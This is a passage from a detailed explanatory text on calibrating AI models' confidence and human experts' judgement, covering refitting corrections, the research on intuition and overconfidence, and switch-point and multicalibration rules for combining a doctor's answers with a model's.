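Zhang and colleagues' remedy is test-time calibration learning (TTCL), which continues training the model on the new questions without their correct answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question. Training treats the most common answer as correct, and the target for the model's confidence in each answer is the share of responses that give it. If 24 responses to a case name pneumonia and 8 name pulmonary embolism, training rewards the model for answering pneumonia. It also moves the stated confidence towards 75% in the pneumonia responses and towards 25% in the embolism responses.

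This training could make the model's most common answer to a question even more common, which would raise that answer's confidence target, until the model gave the same answer every time with full confidence. TTCL therefore takes its targets from a stored record of earlier responses and updates that record by only 1% after each pass through the questions.

On Natural Questions, TTCL lowered the mathematics-trained model's ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised its AUROC from 0.658 to 0.863. Accuracy rose only from 12.6% to 15.0%, so nearly all the improvement was in the model's confidence estimates. An ECE of 0.290 is still too large for anyone to take the model's percentages literally.

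TTCL also depends on agreement among the model's responses being a fair guide to correctness. Zhang and colleagues prove that its training target stays close to the ideal one if the share of responses giving an answer is close to the true chance that the answer is right. The studies of repeated errors described earlier show that this condition can fail. If the model has learned a false claim and repeats it in 30 of 32 responses, TTCL will train it to state that claim with 94% confidence.

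TTCL therefore makes most sense when a team has the model's weights and many unmarked questions, but can't mark even a few dozen. Otherwise, fitting a Platt curve to marked answers from the new subject takes less compute, works on closed models and avoids the risk of treating agreement as correctness. Zhang and colleagues compared TTCL only with methods that use no marked answers and with RLCR trained on the test answers, so nobody yet knows how it compares with such a curve.

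### When to refit

A correction is specific to one model, used in one way, on one mix of questions, so a team should refit it when any of these changes.

- **A new model version.** A curve that Ma and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B's token probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems by 0.458 with isotonic regression and 0.658 with temperature scaling. Those are different model families, and an update within one family may do less damage, but a team can't know this without checking.
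- **A new prompt.** When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second message instead of together with the answer, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, while DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551.
- **A new reasoning setting.** More reasoning can move confidence and accuracy by different amounts, as on SimpleQA.
- **A new mix of questions.** The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B in Shen's study was 0.97 on school science, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

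The effect of a correction also depends on whether the new problems are easier or harder than those used to fit it. Ma and colleagues found that a curve fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K improved its calibration on a harder set, GSMHard, but that a curve fitted on GSMHard increased ECE on GSM8K by about 0.2. Llama was right on 82% of the GSM8K problems and 35% of the GSMHard problems, so the curve fitted on GSMHard lowered its confidence far too much on GSM8K.

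The curve still holds when the mix of cases changes, provided that the model is right as often as before at each confidence level. In the hospital example, the model could report 70% confidence more often without affecting the curve, as long as it was still right 40% of the time when it did. The curve can fail when the same confidence level covers kinds of case that the model gets right at different rates. Suppose half of the 95% reports concern common illnesses, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half concern rare ones, where it is right 65% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time. If rare illnesses grow to four-fifths of these reports, the figure falls to 71%, although the model hasn't changed. A separate curve for each kind of illness prevents this, if there are enough marked cases.

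Some changes happen without notice, such as when a provider updates a model under the same name. A team can catch the larger ones by occasionally marking a fresh random sample and comparing accuracy with the average corrected confidence. If that average is 70% and the correction still holds, accuracy in a sample of 100 should fall within about nine points of it 95% of the time. A larger gap is a good reason to refit the correction.

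## Recording the person's own judgement and how far to trust it

A team that has corrected its model's confidence still has to decide how far to trust the person's. Much of what an experienced nurse, doctor or analyst contributes is intuitive judgement, meaning an answer that comes quickly from experience, without explicit step-by-step reasoning. Some of these answers are excellent and others are little better than guesses, and the person giving them often can't tell which are which.

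### When intuition deserves weight

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes in firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns that link what the person can notice to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. Both conditions follow from treating intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern stored in memory.

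Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. There are early signs of infection to notice, a nurse sees many babies, and tests soon reveal which of them were ill. Some nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how they knew, but researchers who asked them about particular incidents found a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

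Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, because prices change every day, but they fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Stock pickers therefore have no such pattern to learn, even over years of practice, although a run of luck can make them feel skilled.

The second condition can also fail on its own. An emergency doctor who never hears what became of her patients has little chance to learn from them. Feedback can mislead too. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease, so a record of his predictions would have made his judgement look excellent.

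Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. One person can meet those conditions for some tasks and not for others. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. A team should therefore ask about the task rather than the person's seniority.

Where the patterns are weak, even simple formulas tend to do better than people, mainly because they apply the same weak evidence consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the professional in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

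### What a feeling of confidence tracks

Kahneman and Klein doubt that people can tell which of their intuitions are skilled by how sure they feel. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone first thinks it costs 10, and many never check. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

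Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested what confidence tracks. 41 students at the University of Haifa answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions, and a clear majority chose the wrong answer on 13 of the 105.

The experiment measured discrimination with gamma. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer that differ in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right answer had the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. If ties are left out, AUROC is (1 + gamma) / 2.

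| Questions | Number | Gamma | AUROC without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear majority right | 35 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| All | 105 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

On the 13 misleading questions, the students averaged 69.2% confidence and 22.9% accuracy, and most were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Confidence was higher for the popular answer, whether or not it was true. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, report that confidence in the same experiment averaged 70.9% for majority answers and 64.6% for minority answers. They found the same pattern for questions with no right or wrong answer, such as whether people prefer jogging or swimming.

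The explanation proposed in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) is that people draw a few considerations from memory, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel surer the more the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A, and that each person draws seven. About 87% of people will choose A, and 38% of those will have at least six considerations that favour it. Of the 13% who choose B, only 3% will have at least six that favour B. People who choose the popular answer therefore tend to feel surer, whether or not it is true.

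On this account, human confidence resembles the agreement among a model's repeated answers, and a false belief can inflate either.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and historic, and most people said yes. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students got it right.

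Suppose 67 of 100 people say yes and 33 correctly say no, with the average confidences from Koriat's experiment (70.9% for the popular answer and 64.6% for the other). Their average confidence is 69% and their accuracy is 33%. If one person from each side formed a pair and the pair chose the more confident person's answer, they would tend to choose the wrong one. Weighting all 100 votes by confidence would not help either, since it would raise the share for "yes" from 67% to 69%.

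Prelec and colleagues also ask people to predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. If the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the capital is Harrisburg may well expect most others to say "yes". If the average prediction is that 75% will say "yes" and only 67% do, "no" has more votes than predicted and is chosen. MIT News reports that this method produced 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

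The full method requires a group, but one expert can use part of it. A doctor who writes "most colleagues would say pneumonia, but I think it is an embolism" has considered and rejected the popular answer, which a percentage alone would not show.

Confidence can still be useful. The popular answer to an ordinary question is usually right, and when it is, confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence tracks how reliable a choice is, and only indirectly how accurate it is. The risk of misplaced confidence is greatest in cases that look typical but are not, such as a rare disease with the symptoms of a common one.

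### How well people are calibrated

The largest public set of probability judgements by national security officials shows severe overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They answered quickly, so the results reflect their intuitions rather than careful analysis.

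Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They did have relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their probabilities were so extreme that 96% of the officials would have scored better by being less certain about every statement.

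On the log-odds scale from the first section, a straight line through the results at 90% and 10% has α ≈ 0.24 and β ≈ −0.24. The low α means that the officials' stated probabilities were far too extreme, and the negative β means that they were too inclined to believe statements. On this line, a stated 70% corresponds to about 49%.

Friedman tested the inclination to believe by asking some officials how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely its opposite was. For example, some judged whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others judged whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%.

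People with less expertise had similar biases. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that Friedman has found similar biases in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. In the cell-image experiment described in the first section, novices had an α of about 0.28.

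Regular forecasters do better. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people to forecast international events, and outcomes they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. If β is zero, this gives an α of about 0.59. An hour of online training improved the forecasts of a randomly chosen group, and the project also identified a small group of highly accurate "superforecasters". But a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were underconfident, so advice to be less sure would have made their forecasts worse.

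The choice of questions may explain part of these differences. According to Koriat and Adiv, Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have argued that overconfidence is partly an artefact of researchers' preference for tricky questions. Overconfidence largely disappeared in several studies that drew questions at random from a subject. Friedman did not draw questions at random, so the 33-point gap at 90% may not apply to an official's daily work. But the argument cannot explain why the probabilities given to opposite statements added up to 110%, because one statement in each pair had to be false whatever the topic.

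A short warning also helped. Some officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began, and their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Friedman calls the bias tractable, which seems a little generous, because 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% to everything. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted. (A later section covers training with an AI model.)

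### People and models judging the same arguments

Two studies from 2026 compare people with models on judgements that people normally make by intuition. In one, *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 Americans news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Participants rated how logical each comment was, and how confident they were in that rating, on scales from 1 to 5. Each group saw the comments either without a label or labelled as the work of a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. Three models rated the same comments under the same labels.

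The table shows the average ratings for logic. The models' ratings are averaged over all the labels. The people's rating of 3.84 is averaged over all groups because the groups' ratings of sound comments hardly differed.

| Judge | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
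| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

Nahar and colleagues emphasise that the labels influenced people but hardly affected the models. The table also shows that people without a label separated sound comments from fallacious ones at least as well as any model. Adding an irrelevant label removed most of that ability, yet the people who saw it were no less confident. A team should therefore hide such cues where it can, for example by removing the author's name from a report before anyone judges its reasoning.

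People and models also made different mistakes. People rated hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, as among the most logical of the fallacies, but they were less confident than usual about them. The models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and to tradition, and were more confident about the appeals that misled them. On these fallacies, only people's confidence gave a useful warning of error. The evidence is thin because the 48 articles provided only about six comments for each type of fallacy, and expert annotators disagree substantially about which comments in this dataset are fallacious.

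A team needs judges who make different mistakes, so that one can catch the other's errors. But people and models may share popular misconceptions, since models learn from what people write. The smallest model in Shen's study, for example, was badly overconfident on a test of such misconceptions.

Models also seem to give similar estimates of which questions are hard. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that one model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. This resembles Koriat's finding that a person's confidence partly reflects what other people would answer. So if a doctor and a model are both confident in the textbook diagnosis, the second opinion may add less than it seems to.

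### When there is no single right answer

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied judgements that have no answer key. They took 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, and split each into two, which gave 210 inferences from a situation to a possible effect. They illustrate the idea with a highway accident, where the possible effect is worse traffic than usual. For each inference, 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of the effect from 0 to 100, and eight models gave 30 ratings each.

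People and models mostly agreed on inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely. On the rest, people's ratings varied widely around the middle of the scale, while models avoided the middle and varied much less. Raising the temperature or assigning the models different personas did not produce human-like variation. More reasoning did not significantly change a model's typical rating for any of the 30 inferences the researchers checked. A new group of people closely reproduced the first group's average ratings (rank correlation of 0.98).

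Kamath and colleagues take the models' extreme ratings as a sign of overconfidence. That is plausible, but the study cannot show it, because nobody knows how often these effects follow. Closeness to the average human rating measures how human-like a model is, not how accurate it is, since many people can agree on a wrong answer, as with the Philadelphia question.

Outcomes would settle the matter where they exist. Suppose that people put the chance of worse traffic at 55% and a model puts it at 85%. If traffic did get worse after 60 of 100 such accidents, the expected Brier score would be 0.2425 for the people and 0.3025 for the model. Without outcomes, a team has two weaker options:

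- **Check for consistency.** The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%. A judge who fails this test is miscalibrated somewhere, but one who passes may still be wrong.
- **Agree on a stand-in for the truth beforehand**, such as the majority view of three specialists who have not seen either judgement. The record then measures how well the judge predicts those specialists, and the team should describe it that way.

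If neither is possible, the case does not belong in a calibration record.

### The recording procedure

A person's judgement is most useful if they record it before seeing the model's answer. In a typical anchoring experiment, people first say whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, and then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein expect estimates to differ by about $35,000 depending on whether that figure is $30,000 or $100,000, and the people affected confidently deny it. A model's answer could act as an anchor too, and a later section describes how people's confidence moves towards the model's.

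1. **Define the question and what will settle it.** "What is causing this patient's breathlessness?" might be settled by a scan or by the diagnosis at discharge.
2. **Write down the first answer and its probability.** If the person then works through the case, record the second answer and probability separately. A record that mixes quick and considered answers does not show how good either kind is.
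3. **Note the main alternative.** Thinking about how the first answer could be wrong counteracts the tendency to believe whatever is under consideration.
4. **Note any private information**, or write "none". The next section covers how to use it.
5. **Look at the model's answer**, and leave the earlier entries unchanged.
6. **Add the outcome when it is known**, for every case and not only the memorable ones.

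A completed entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Cause of breathlessness, settled by the diagnosis at discharge |
| First answer | Pulmonary embolism, 70% |
| After working through the case | Pulmonary embolism, 80% |
| Main alternative | Pneumonia |
| Private information | Long flight last week, not in the notes |
| Outcome | Pulmonary embolism |

The scale needs explaining, because people differ in how they use both numbers and words. Statements that officials in Friedman's study called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Kamath and colleagues gave participants a labelled scale and five practice questions with feedback. The table shows the upper half of that scale, with an added column for the error rate each label implies.

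| Probability | Label | Wrong answers to expect in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Totally even chance | 10 |
| 51–65% | Somewhat likely | 7 to 10 |
| 66–84% | Likely | 3 to 7 |
| 85–94% | Highly likely | 1 to 3 |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | 1 or fewer |
| 100% | Absolutely certain | None, ever |

The lower end of the confidence scale depends on the number of options. A guess should be rated 50% when there are two options, as in Koriat's experiment, and 25% when there are four equally likely ones. The upper end is for answers the person could not imagine being wrong.

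### How much a personal record can show

A person's record, like a model's, can be used to compare confidence with accuracy and to fit a correction. But people produce answers slowly. A doctor who records five suitable cases a week needs four weeks to reach 20 cases, 20 weeks to reach 100 and 80 weeks to reach 400.

Suppose the doctor is right 75% of the time throughout. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for her true accuracy. The last column is for a single confidence level, assuming that she spreads her answers evenly over five levels and is right 75% of the time at that one.

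| Cases | Right | True accuracy overall | True accuracy at one confidence level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 30% to 95% (3 of 4 right) |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% | 53% to 89% (15 of 20 right) |
| 400 | 300 | 71% to 79% | 65% to 83% (60 of 80 right) |

Twenty cases are enough to detect only gross overconfidence. An average confidence of 90% would fall just outside the interval, but 85% would not. A hundred cases are enough to detect the gap between 85% and 75%, and 400 are just enough for 80% and 75%. Even with 400, the doctor's accuracy at a single confidence level remains uncertain by about nine points either way. If she is better at some types of task than others, the record also has to be split by type, which leaves fewer cases in each part.

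Judging past cases with known outcomes can build a record faster, provided the cases resemble current ones and the person does not remember them. Friedman's surveys collected 30 to 40 judgements from each official in one sitting.

Another remedy is to start from colleagues' results and give the personal record more weight as it grows. Suppose a doctor has been right in 18 of the first 20 cases in which she reported 90% confidence, while her colleagues are right 70% of the time at that level. Counting the colleagues' results as 20 extra cases, 14 of them right, gives her an estimated accuracy of (18 + 14) / 40 = 80%. If she is still right 90% of the time after 400 cases at that level, the estimate becomes (360 + 14) / 420, or 89%. The number of extra cases is a matter of judgement, and fewer than 20 makes sense if colleagues differ widely.

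## Choosing between the AI's answer and one's own

Once both confidences are corrected, the simplest way to settle a disagreement is to follow whichever judge is more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers reduced this choice to one number, the switch point, which is the model confidence at which the model's expected accuracy equals the person's. The person takes the model's answer when its confidence is at or above the switch point and otherwise keeps her own. A doctor could also merge the two judgements into one probability or let a program assign each case to one side, as the next section describes.

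### The switch-point rule

Li and Steyvers assume that the log-odds of the model's confidence follow one normal distribution (a bell curve) when the model is right and another when it is wrong, with the same spread but a lower mean. Their formulas use these quantities:

- h is the person's chance of being right on this case.
- a is the model's overall accuracy.
- μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean log-odds of the model's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong.
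- σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds around each mean.
- d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which measures discrimination.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. AUROC equals Φ(d / √2).

Before seeing the model's confidence, the person can only assume that the model is right with probability a. The confidence then raises or lowers that probability, depending on whether it is more typical of the model's right answers or its wrong ones. If L is the log-odds of the reported confidence, Bayes' rule gives

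log-odds that the model is right = log-odds(a) + [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²] × [L − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2].

This is a straight line in L, so it is a Platt curve like the one in the section on corrections. Setting the left side equal to log-odds(h) and solving for L gives the switch point:

log-odds of switch point = σ² × [log-odds(h) − log-odds(a)] / (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 70%. The log-odds of the model's reported confidence average +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds of 80% and 70% are 1.39 and 0.85. The switch point therefore has log-odds of (1.39 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.27, which is a reported confidence of 57%.

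A doctor who is right 80% of the time should defer to this model once it reports 57% confidence, because the model is underconfident and its answers at that level are right 80% of the time. If the team had recalibrated the model, it would report 80% for those answers, and the rule would be to follow it when its corrected confidence is higher than one's own. A doctor who compared the uncorrected confidence with her own would wait until the model reported 80%, and their joint accuracy would be 85% instead of the 88% that the rule achieves.

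The 88% comes from a second formula:

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [log-odds(h) − log-odds(a)] / d − d / 2.

The first square brackets contain the share of cases in which the model's confidence is below the switch point. The doctor answers these cases and is right with probability h. The last term is the share of cases in which the model's confidence reaches the switch point and its answer is right. In the example, d is 2 and r is −0.73. Out of 1,000 cases, the model is right in 700 and wrong in 300, and its confidence reaches the switch point in 537 of the cases it gets right and 31 of those it gets wrong. The doctor answers the remaining 432 herself and gets 346 right, for a total of 883 correct answers.

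Most of that gain depends on discrimination. If the two means were only half a standard deviation apart, at +0.25 and −0.25, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.64 and the switch point would rise to 75%. The doctor would follow the model in 17% of cases instead of 57%, and joint accuracy would be about 81%, barely better than the doctor alone.

A doctor is surer of some answers than of others, so the switch point should vary from case to case. The table uses the model from the first example.

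| Doctor's chance of being right | Switch point (reported confidence) | Cases in which she follows the model | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 73% | 78% |
| 70% | 50% | 64% | 84% |
| 80% | 57% | 57% | 88% |
| 90% | 66% | 45% | 93% |
| 95% | 74% | 34% | 96% |

### Trading accuracy for discrimination

The formula implies that a less accurate model can help a person more if its discrimination is better. The model in the example is right only 70% of the time, but a doctor who uses it is right 88% of the time. A model with the weaker discrimination (an AUROC of 0.64) would itself have to be right 88% of the time to help the doctor as much. Discrimination stops mattering if the person has almost no chance of being right, because she should then follow the model every time.

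Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 Americans, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, had a chance to revise their own, and then learned the right answer. Each participant worked with one of five assistants. The last column of the table applies the formula to someone with a 55% chance of being right on every trial, because participants averaged 55% accuracy before seeing the assistant's answer.

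| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The 55%-accurate assistant was no better at the task than the participants, but it helped them more than three of the four 66%-accurate assistants did, because participants could tell from its confidence which of its answers to take. People who worked with it were right 21 percentage points more often than either they or the assistant had been alone.

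The participants used the advice fairly well. With three of the assistants they fell two to four points short of the formula, and with the other two they did slightly better than it, probably because their own confidence also varied usefully between trials.

The result is of limited use for choosing a language model. An AUROC of 0.99 is higher than any reported for the language models in earlier sections, many of which were between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the assistant's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points to accuracy after advice. More accurate models also tend to discriminate better. Across 102 variants of older open models, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC on a reading test, so a team will not often have to choose between them. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites this work as a reason to prioritise discrimination. That seems right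 when two models are close in accuracy. When they are not, a team can put both measures into the formula.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the person is calibrated, that she knows how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy, and that her errors are unrelated to the model's.

Moderate overconfidence does limited damage. If the doctor in the example were right 80% of the time but felt 95% sure, she would use a switch point of 74% instead of 57%, and joint accuracy would fall from 88% to 86%. If she felt 99% sure, joint accuracy would fall to 83%, and she would lose most of the model's benefit. She can avoid this by using the accuracy from her own record instead of how sure she feels.

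Even without being told to, people seem to adjust in the right direction, relying more on the AI when they are less confident in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was at the lowest of five levels and 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. This was an unplanned analysis of only 27 people. The relevant confidence is what the person had before seeing the AI's, because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's.

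Participants in the dot experiment could learn what their assistant's confidence meant because they saw the right answer within seconds. Where feedback is slower, a team should show its members corrected confidences or a table of switch points like the one above.

In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers tested the formula by having a program, rather than people, choose between the answers. They paired people's recorded image classifications with those of 20 versions of five image classifiers, giving 4,000 simulated pairs. People had rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers replaced each rating with that person's actual accuracy at that level. The program then chose the answer with the higher expected accuracy. The formula's predictions correlated with the results at 0.92. This is a favourable test, because the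 researchers estimated each pair's accuracy from the same images on which they tested the pair. In these simulations, the person's discrimination improved joint accuracy about as much as the model's did.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two judges' errors are independent. If they are, a disagreement lowers both judges' chances of being right but doesn't change which chance is higher, so the rule still picks the answer more likely to be right. But a case that is hard for the model is often hard for the doctor too. In the worked example, the doctor answers 432 of 1,000 cases herself, and the formula assumes that she gets 80% of them right. If she got only 70% of them right and did correspondingly better on the rest, joint accuracy would be 84%. If she got 61% right, joint accuracy would be 80%, the same as for the doctor alone.

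A team can check this by looking up the person's accuracy on past cases where the model was unsure. If it is much lower than her overall accuracy, the team should use the lower figure in the formula for those cases.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes how much information the AI adds to what the person already knows from how well the person uses it. The AI adds less when its information overlaps more with the person's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the errors of person and AI are negatively correlated, the person has strategies that guarantee an improvement. Calibration alone does not guarantee an improvement. According to *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), any fixed rule that makes real use of two calibrated judges will be less accurate than the worse judge for some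 populations of cases.

### Private information

Private information breaks independence, and no choice of threshold can restore it. Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate the probability that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. The model is given only a blood test result, while the doctor has the result and also sees the patient. Here are their estimates for 800 past patients, with the number who had a clot.

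| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | With a clot | Share with a clot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 10% | 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 600 patients the model gave a 20% chance of a clot, 120 had one, as did 60 of the 200 patients it gave a 30% chance. The doctor's estimates of 10% and 60% also match the observed rates. But among the patients the doctor suspected of having a clot, those with a higher estimate from the model were less likely to have one.

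If the blood test looks reassuring and the doctor still suspects a clot, she must have seen something else, such as a swollen leg after a long flight. If the test is worrying, her suspicion may rest mostly on the test, which the model has already taken into account. Her estimate of 60% therefore reflects much stronger private evidence when the model's estimate is 20% than when it is 30%.

The best policy is to diagnose a clot only when the doctor's estimate is 60% and the model's is 20%, which gets 680 of the 800 patients right (85%). No sensible threshold produces this policy, because the policy requires the doctor to drop her diagnosis when the model's estimate rises. If a higher estimate from either the doctor or the model may never turn a "yes" into a "no", the best policy is to diagnose a clot whenever the doctor's estimate is 60%. That gets 660 patients right (82.5%), the same number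 the doctor would get right without the model.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such cases exist for a wide range of goals, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the outcome becomes more frequent as the person's confidence rises. More training on blood tests would not help, because the model's estimate can be exactly right given its inputs and still cause the problem. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

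The threshold for acting also matters. If missing a clot were nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of a clot. Both groups of patients she is suspicious about would qualify, so the reversal between 80% and 40% would do no harm.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the person's private information is enough to answer the question and the model's information is useless. A calibrated model would then give the overall frequency for every case, and people who relied on it instead of their own knowledge would lose the most.

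Formulas often match or beat professionals, so a team should check that its experts have private information before designing around it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether an expert's predictions still relate to the outcomes among cases that look the same to the model. A rough version is to compare cases with the same model confidence. Of the patients with a model estimate of 20%, 8% had a clot when the doctor said 10%, and 80% had one when she said 60%, so she clearly had information that was missing from the model's estimate.

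Some organisations create this difference deliberately. In the child-protection agency studied in *Better Together?* (2025), the algorithm received only a family's history, while workers also saw the current concerns. The agency chose this partly to remind workers that their own diligence still mattered. The paper suggests that this choice contributed to the good joint results, and that giving an algorithm more data isn't always better when people make the final decision. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the algorithm with one that received more data.

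### Human-aligned calibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that a model's confidence should be aligned with the person's as well as calibrated. Alignment means that the outcome never becomes less frequent when either confidence rises and the other stays the same or rises too. In symbols, for any person's confidence h ≤ h′ and model's confidence b ≤ b′,

Pr(outcome | h, b) − Pr(outcome | h′, b′) ≤ α,

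where α = 0 is perfect alignment. The definition also lets a small fraction of the cases at each level of the person's confidence break the condition. The largest value of the left side is the maximum alignment error. For the blood-clot table it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

Their main theorem states that if the confidences are aligned to within α, some rule that never turns a "yes" into a "no" as confidence rises comes close to the best possible rule:

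shortfall ≤ α × (G₁ + 1.5 × G₀)

G₁ is the gain from saying "yes" rather than "no" when the outcome is present, and G₀ is the gain from saying "no" rather than "yes" when it is absent. If a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, both gains are 1 and the shortfall is at most 2.5α. With perfect alignment, there is no shortfall. With an α of 0.02, the sensible rule loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. The bound is loose, and for the blood-clot table it allows a loss of 100 percentage points when the actual loss is 2.5.

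Multicalibration achieves alignment by calibrating the model separately within each level of the person's confidence. One method takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, and sort them by the confidence the person recorded before seeing the model's, for example into low, medium and high.
2. Within each level, order the cases by the model's confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
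3. Calculate how often the outcome occurred in each bin.
4. For a new case, find the person's level and the model's bin, and show the frequency from step 3 in place of the model's own number.

In the blood-clot example, the model's 20% would become 8% when the doctor says 10%, and 80% when she says 60%. Its 30% would become 20% or 40%. If the doctor then diagnosed a clot whenever the displayed number exceeded 50%, she would get 85% of the patients right.

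The corrected number already includes the doctor's opinion, so she should not adjust it again for her own confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues call this kind of model "human-aware". The doctor also has to commit to an estimate first, because the program needs it to calculate the number.

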